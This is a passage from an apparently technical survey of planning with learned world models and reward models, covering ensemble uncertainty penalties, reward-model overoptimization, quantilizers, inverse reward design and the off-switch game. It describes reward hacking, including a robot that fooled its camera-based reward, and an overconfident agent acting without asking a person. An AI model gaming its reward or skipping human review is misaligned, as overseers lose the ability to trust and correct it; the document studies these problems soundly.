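In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues add five small prediction networks to DreamerV3, a widely used agent that trains its policy on imagined trajectories. They use disagreement among these networks to give the agent a bonus that encourages exploration, and also to filter the imagined trajectories. The method flags a state if the networks' disagreement about it is more than two standard deviations above the average for states predicted the same number of steps ahead, and discards a trajectory if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

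The threshold depends on the step because disagreement normally rises along a trajectory. In a driving simulator, a single threshold for all steps performed worse. The full method raised the average distance driven there from 391 to 502 metres, and exploration and filtering each helped on their own. The measure of crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, roughly in proportion to the distance. On six robot control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues had chosen tasks on which DreamerV3 did relatively poorly from images.

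These results suggest that disagreement can identify harmful training trajectories, at least when the agent keeps collecting data. But the filter removes only unusually uncertain trajectories. If most trajectories become unreliable together, the average rises and the filter lets them through. The experiments also measured performance after training, which is a weaker test than using a planner whose search can find model errors at every decision. A direct test would enlarge the search while keeping the penalty fixed, which the main experiments in these recent papers mostly don't do.

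### What current systems use

Later methods still use forms of the ideas from 2018 to 2020. RWM-U and EfficientTDMPC penalize disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models. TD-MPC2 relies on a short lookahead, and MRS.Q uses an ensemble of value functions.

Training and running several copies of a large video model takes a lot of compute. The additional networks from Liu and colleagues are small and share the main model's representation. *Second Thoughts* (2026) instead uses repeated random predictions from one world model as a reference when comparing actions. This avoids the need for an ensemble, but the predictions can all contain the same error. The DINO-WM planners that Jia and colleagues studied do not penalize uncertainty.

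*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* treats the members of an ensemble as different possible worlds and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. Memory lets the policy adapt as its observations reveal which world it is in. An uncertain plan is then acceptable if the policy can recover from a bad outcome. The method still requires at least one ensemble member's predictions to be roughly right.

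## Planners aimed at goals that people intend

Most of the planners described so far used a reward that researchers could write down, such as the distance between a block and its target. People usually care about more than such a reward measures. For example, someone who asks a robot arm to move a block also wants the glass of water beside it to stay upright. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a network that estimates how people would rate an outcome. When a planner applies a reward model to predicted outcomes, the resulting score contains the errors of both the world model and the reward model.

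### Dynamics error and goal error

Let $o$ be the real outcome of a plan and $\hat o$ the predicted one. Let $U$ be what an outcome is truly worth to the people concerned, and $\hat U$ the reward model's estimate. The planner's score is $\hat U(\hat o)$, and its distance from the true worth splits into two parts:

$$\hat U(\hat o) - U(o) \;=\; \underbrace{\big[\hat U(\hat o) - \hat U(o)\big]}_{\text{dynamics error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[\hat U(o) - U(o)\big]}_{\text{goal error}}.$$

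The dynamics error is the drop in score when the real outcome replaces the predicted one. The goal error is how much the reward model overestimates the value of the real outcome.

Suppose the arm has three plans. A slow push leaves the block short of where the world model predicts, and the reward model penalizes its slowness, which the person doesn't mind. A fast push leaves the block closer to the target than predicted but scratches the table, which the reward model doesn't penalize. In a sweep, the forearm drags the block and knocks over the glass. The world model wrongly predicts that the block will reach the target, and the reward model doesn't penalize the spilled water.

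| Plan | True worth | Goal error | Dynamics error | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | 10 | −2 | +2 | 10 |
| Fast push | 8 | +3 | −2 | 9 |
| Sweep | 6 | +3 | +3 | 12 |

The planner picks the sweep, the worst plan, because both of its errors are positive. With exact predictions the scores would be 8, 11 and 9, and the planner would pick the fast push. With an exact reward model and the same dynamics errors they would be 12, 6 and 9, and it would pick the slow push.

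The same thing happens on average over many plans. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and each plan's score is the sum of its true worth, goal error and dynamics error, which are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation 1. The highest score then averages 5.61, with 1.87 from each component. With a perfect world model, the chosen plan's true worth and goal error average 2.29 each, as in the earlier example with a single source of error. Better predictions lead to a better plan here, but they also increase the chosen plan's goal error, because the score now varies with two components instead of three.

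Better predictions can make the outcome worse when the goal is bad, because dynamics errors make the planner less effective at pursuing it. In the earlier example, true worth has variance 1, the goal error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, so a higher score means a worse option on average. If independent dynamics errors add a variance of 2, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true worth of −0.81. With a perfect world model, this average falls to −1.15.

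### Reward hacking and its link to model exploitation

Reward hacking is the counterpart of model exploitation for goal errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it for a true reward and a proxy, which is the reward that the agent optimizes. If $J$ and $\tilde J$ are a policy's returns under the true reward and the proxy, the pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies with

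$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi).$$

This is a value inversion in which the two returns come from different rewards instead of different dynamics.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never strictly prefers a worse choice, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so the pair is hackable. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 per room is unhackable when the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot then prefers cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

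Skalse and colleagues' strict definition counts a proxy as hackable if it wrongly orders a single pair of policies, even if no agent would ever choose either one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a narrower definition. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and they count a proxy as hackable if fully optimizing it leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's. By that standard, a planner that falls short of the best possible true return but still improves on the reference policy has not hacked its reward.

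The two kinds of error are formally related. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every exploitable pair of dynamics models yields a hackable pair of rewards. Suppose that in the real world π earns more than π′, but the world model ranks π′ higher. Let $F$ and $F'$ list how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real world, with later visits discounted. Now define a new reward $R' = F' - F$, which is positive for whatever π′ does more often. A policy's return is the sum of rewards weighted by these visit counts, so under the new reward, π′ beats π by

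$$\langle R', F'\rangle - \langle R', F\rangle \;=\; \lVert F' - F\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

π has a higher return than π′ under the true reward but a lower one under the new reward, so the two rewards form a hackable pair even though the dynamics contain no error.

Not every goal error has an equivalent dynamics error. Suppose the true reward is 1 whenever the agent takes one action and the proxy reward is 1 whenever it takes another, regardless of the state. An agent that follows the proxy gets no true reward. But no dynamics model could cause this mistake in an agent that plans with the true reward, because that reward doesn't depend on where actions lead.

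The link is limited because the proof constructs a reward that reproduces one wrong ranking, and people might never design or learn such a reward. Remedies for reward hacking also don't automatically carry over to dynamics models. Skalse and colleagues show that for almost any finite list of policies, some proxy differs from the true reward in a nontrivial way without being hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for dynamics models.

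### Which errors experience corrects

When the arm carries out the sweep, its camera shows the block stopping short. This contradicts the world model's prediction, and retraining on the new data can fix it. The same data don't contradict the reward model, which rates the real outcome 9, spilled water included, and will rate the next spill just as highly. Correcting the reward model requires a person to see the spill and object to it.

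This asymmetry is inferred from what each network learns from and has not been proved. It fits a distinction in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper describes a designer's uncertainty about the environment as partly empirical, meaning that the designer lacks facts about the world. In its model, designers are uncertain about their own preferences only because they haven't had time to spell them out. Watching the robot at work can reduce the empirical uncertainty, but it doesn't spell out anyone's preferences.

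The asymmetry is weaker where outcomes are easy to check. If a plan must produce a program that passes a test or a sum that is correct, a goal error can be found as quickly as a dynamics error. The present state of the world also contains information about human preferences, as Marklund and colleagues note, because past human activity has shaped it. A glass standing upright in a busy room suggests that people there take care not to knock it over, and an agent could learn this without anyone rating its work.

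In other cases, experience corrects the dynamics error too late. If the sweep breaks the glass, the prediction is visibly wrong, but the correction helps only with the next glass. When an outcome is irreversible and affects everything afterwards, or when consequences take years to appear, there may be no later occasion to use the correction.

Misleading observations can hide both errors. Skalse and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and its reward model wrongly rewarded this. A world model that predicts camera images can predict such an image perfectly, so executing the plan confirms the prediction. A person who sees only the same image may also approve the result.

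Bhamidipaty and colleagues warned that asking people to rate whether imagined outcomes succeed can train the reward model to favour an error in the world model.

### What happens when search optimizes a reward model

The best measurements of goal error come from language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The answer is the outcome, so there are no dynamics to predict, and any harm from selection comes from goal error.

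The classic study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. As N grew, the learned score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. The true score followed

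$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

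The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at about 1,400 answers. At 60,000 answers the true score is still 1.16, so a planner that overshoots the best N by a factor of 40 loses little. The score falls slowly because d grows only with the square root of log N. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N can, so it can go well past the peak.

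In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found larger losses using a small language model and up to N = 512 answers per question. They judged true quality only by whether the final answer was correct. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and the penalty is the size of its error, which is larger on unusual answers. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N and at N = 512.

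| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The learned score of the chosen answer cannot fall as N grows, because a larger set of answers includes the smaller one. On BigBench-Hard, more search raised this score while nearly all the correct answers disappeared. The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K but only about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best.

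Part of the penalty's benefit may come simply from favouring well-formatted answers, rather than from detecting errors. Yu and colleagues trained the second network on the language model's typical answers to GSM8K questions, which mostly follow the requested format, so the penalty favours answers that also follow it. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

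More search doesn't always produce a single rise and fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. The proof needs an extra condition, that the true reward has at most one turning point as the learned score rises. Suppose an answer at quantile u of the learned scores has a true reward of $u - 1.776u^2 + 0.924u^3$, which rises, falls and rises again. The average true reward of the chosen answer then increases up to N = 2, decreases until about N = 10 and increases after that. Someone who stopped at the first decline could miss a later improvement, although the difference in this example is tiny.

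Step-by-step search can also do worse than plain sampling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested searches that use a learned model to rate partial solutions and continue only the best ones. One type of model estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution, much like a value function, and another rated whether each step was correct. Both searches beat independent sampling of complete solutions when few samples were drawn, but they improved more slowly and fell behind as the number of samples grew. This is probably because the search discards every solution that starts with a correct first step if the model underrates that step, while independent sampling keeps producing such solutions.

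### How much data a goal requires

More human feedback reduces goal error, but perhaps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the answers' true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and says nothing about the rest. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than picking the best of those 2M. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, and K limits the KL divergence from the original behaviour, the average gain in true reward is at most

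$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This is the familiar square-root-of-log formula for the best of many Gaussians, with limits set by both data and search. Better data don't help when K is smaller than log(1+2pM), and further search can only add overestimation when K is larger.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then used each learned model to choose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gain in true reward across all N. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak gain. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

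The experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent of the variance, which is statistically indistinguishable from the formula's fit for the smallest model. The theory also assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about the others, whereas real reward models generalize. The researchers chose the best N using the true scores, which a planner wouldn't have.

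A more pessimistic argument comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows the true dynamics perfectly, so all of its mistakes are goal errors. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The reward therefore has to identify acceptable outcomes in many different situations. If a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, the proxy must contain at least

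$$\frac{1}{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, v\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average worth. The number v is slightly above the average worth that the agent would produce by optimizing an unrelated goal, and the divergence is between two coins that land heads with these probabilities.

With $V^\dagger$ = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so this would take at least about 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. Still, 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, which is an attainable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement because they think acceptable outcomes are extremely rare among all possible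 outcomes. They suggest that describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

The conclusion therefore depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are and on how well a reward model generalizes. The theorem assumes rewards are independent across outcomes, and an extension allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between them. Human preferences have much more structure than that. For example, a reward model that has learned that people dislike spilled water doesn't need to relearn this for every table.

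### Quantilizers

Since full optimization causes the harm, Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 to optimize less, using a planner called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution P over plans, for example the plans that people would propose. It ranks these plans by estimated worth and picks one at random from the top fraction q, measured by probability under P.

Restricting P to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

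$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;=\; \sum_p P_q(p)\,c(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p P(p)\,c(p) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_P[c].$$

If human plans cause an average of 0.02 in unintended damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 0.2 on average, and this bound holds even if nobody knows what the damage consists of. The damage can be any real consequence of a plan, so the bound covers dynamics errors as well as goal errors. Taylor also showed that quantilizing achieves the highest estimated worth of any way of choosing plans that guarantees such a bound no matter how much damage each plan causes.

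Best-of-N sampling satisfies nearly the same bound. A plan p can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N·P(p), so the expected cost is at most N times that of the base distribution. In the worst case, choosing the best of 10 plans is therefore about as safe as using a quantilizer with q = 0.1. At N = 512, the bound is too weak to rule out the collapse that Yu and colleagues measured.

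The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If one human plan in a thousand is disastrous and the estimate rates those plans highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always picks a disaster. Repeated use also weakens the bound. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 successive decisions with q = 0.5 can make some sequences of actions $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as they are under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trustworthy distribution over whole plans. If people would almost never think of a good plan, a quantilizer will almost never choose it, so it gives up some of the advantages of search.

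### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes how the agent interprets its reward. It assumes that the designer chose a reward $\tilde w$ because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, $\tilde M$. The agent then infers which true rewards w are plausible:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(w)\, P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M).$$

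The last factor is large when the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$ would earn a high return under w. Suppose the designer tested the arm's reward only on tables without a glass. A true reward that strongly penalizes spills explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores them, so the agent remains uncertain about spills. If a sweep scores 12 apart from the spill, and the spill could plausibly be worth −10, 0 or +10, a cautious agent gives the sweep its worst-case score of 2 and prefers a push that scores 9. In the original experiments, a simulated robot learned to avoid lava this way, although the designer's test map had contained none.

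This method requires the agent to notice that the new situation differs in a way that might matter. If its representation treats water on the table as part of the background, the agent has no uncertainty about the water, and the worst case is the same as the average. But a very cautious agent may avoid every new object. The method also relies on a correct model of how designers choose rewards, and choices people make in a hurry may not fit that model.

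### Agents that ask first

An uncertain agent can leave the decision to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in the off-switch game. The robot can carry out a plan of unknown worth U, switch itself off for a worth of 0, or propose the plan and let a person decide. If the person approves exactly when U is positive, asking is worth

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0),$$

so it is never worse than acting or switching off. For example, a plan worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4 has an expected worth of −2. Asking is worth 6, because the person stops the plan when it is bad.

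In this example, asking is still worth 3.2 if the person decides wrongly with probability 0.2. But if the robot believes that the plan is good with probability 0.95, it estimates that acting is worth 8.5 and asking 7.4, so it acts without asking, although the plan is really worth −2. Selection makes this kind of overconfidence likely, because a planner that doesn't correct for the optimizer's curse is most overconfident about the plan it has chosen. It will therefore ask too rarely when asking matters most.

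Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) designed an idealized pessimistic agent. It evaluates its options under the worst of a set of plausible world models, which also predict reward, and it sometimes lets a human mentor act instead. They proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it also very probably never causes a kind of event that has not happened before. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and the agent would need far too much computation to build.

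### The dispute over optimizing against a grader

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that such safeguards start from a bad design. Turner considers an agent that searches for whatever plan a grader rates highest, where the grader could be a reward model or even a simulated person. Some of the enormous number of possible plans would get absurdly high ratings for bad reasons, such as a description that confuses the grader. An agent that finds such a plan has done what its designers built it to do. A better search is more likely to find one, so the grader has to withstand ever stronger attacks from the agent it is supposed to guide.

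Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about how highly their mother rates their work. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner argues that, similarly, an agent whose training leads it to pursue the intended result directly would not look for plans that mislead its own evaluation, because such plans don't produce the result. Its values could then be imperfect without being dangerous, since nothing would be searching for their weaknesses.

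One reply is that any agent that compares plans must rate them, and a learned rating has errors wherever it is located. The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on an intent to deceive, so it also affects an agent that sincerely pursues the intended result and picks the highest-rated of a million plans. Turner answers that a sensible agent would instead think of a few plans that seem promising for good reasons and be suspicious of ones that look too good.

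The disagreement, then, is mainly about what training produces. If agents generate a few sensible plans, their evaluations need to be accurate only on those plans. If developers add a large search because it improves measured performance, errors on strange plans also matter. Skalse and colleagues start from a different place but come close to Turner's view, suggesting that learned rewards may be best used to help train policies rather than as specifications to optimize. They add that their strict definition makes the case look stronger than it is.

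### The case that the errors stay manageable

Several results support a more optimistic view. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data both raised the true score after optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but beyond that, all reward models improved with more data. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. Its true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true scores was almost identical.

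Imperfect goals don't always cause reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers deliberately designed flawed rewards for a range of tasks. Optimizing those rewards led to hacking in 5 of 9 cases. People can also repair a reward once they have seen what it leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, for its own repair method, that fully optimizing the corrected reward does no worse than a reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but not under Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition.

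The argument for catastrophe does not rule out limited search. Marklund and colleagues prove that if uninformed policies differ in true worth, then however few bits the designer provides, optimizing some proxy by some positive amount gives a better result than an uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or an estimate of how large the improvement is. They also mention that learning preferences continually while the agent acts might let it keep more of its abilities, since their impossibility result concerns fixed objectives.

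In practice, it is hard to know when to stop searching. Khalaf and colleagues' method finds the best N in advance, but it needs a sample of outcomes with true scores. Such a sample is easy to obtain for answers to mathematics problems, but the right limit can differ greatly between tasks. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that lowered accuracy by 8 points on GSM8K at N = 512 lowered it by almost 16 on BigBench-Hard. For a plan that unfolds over years, or one with irreversible effects, people may have to set the limit without having judged any comparable outcomes.
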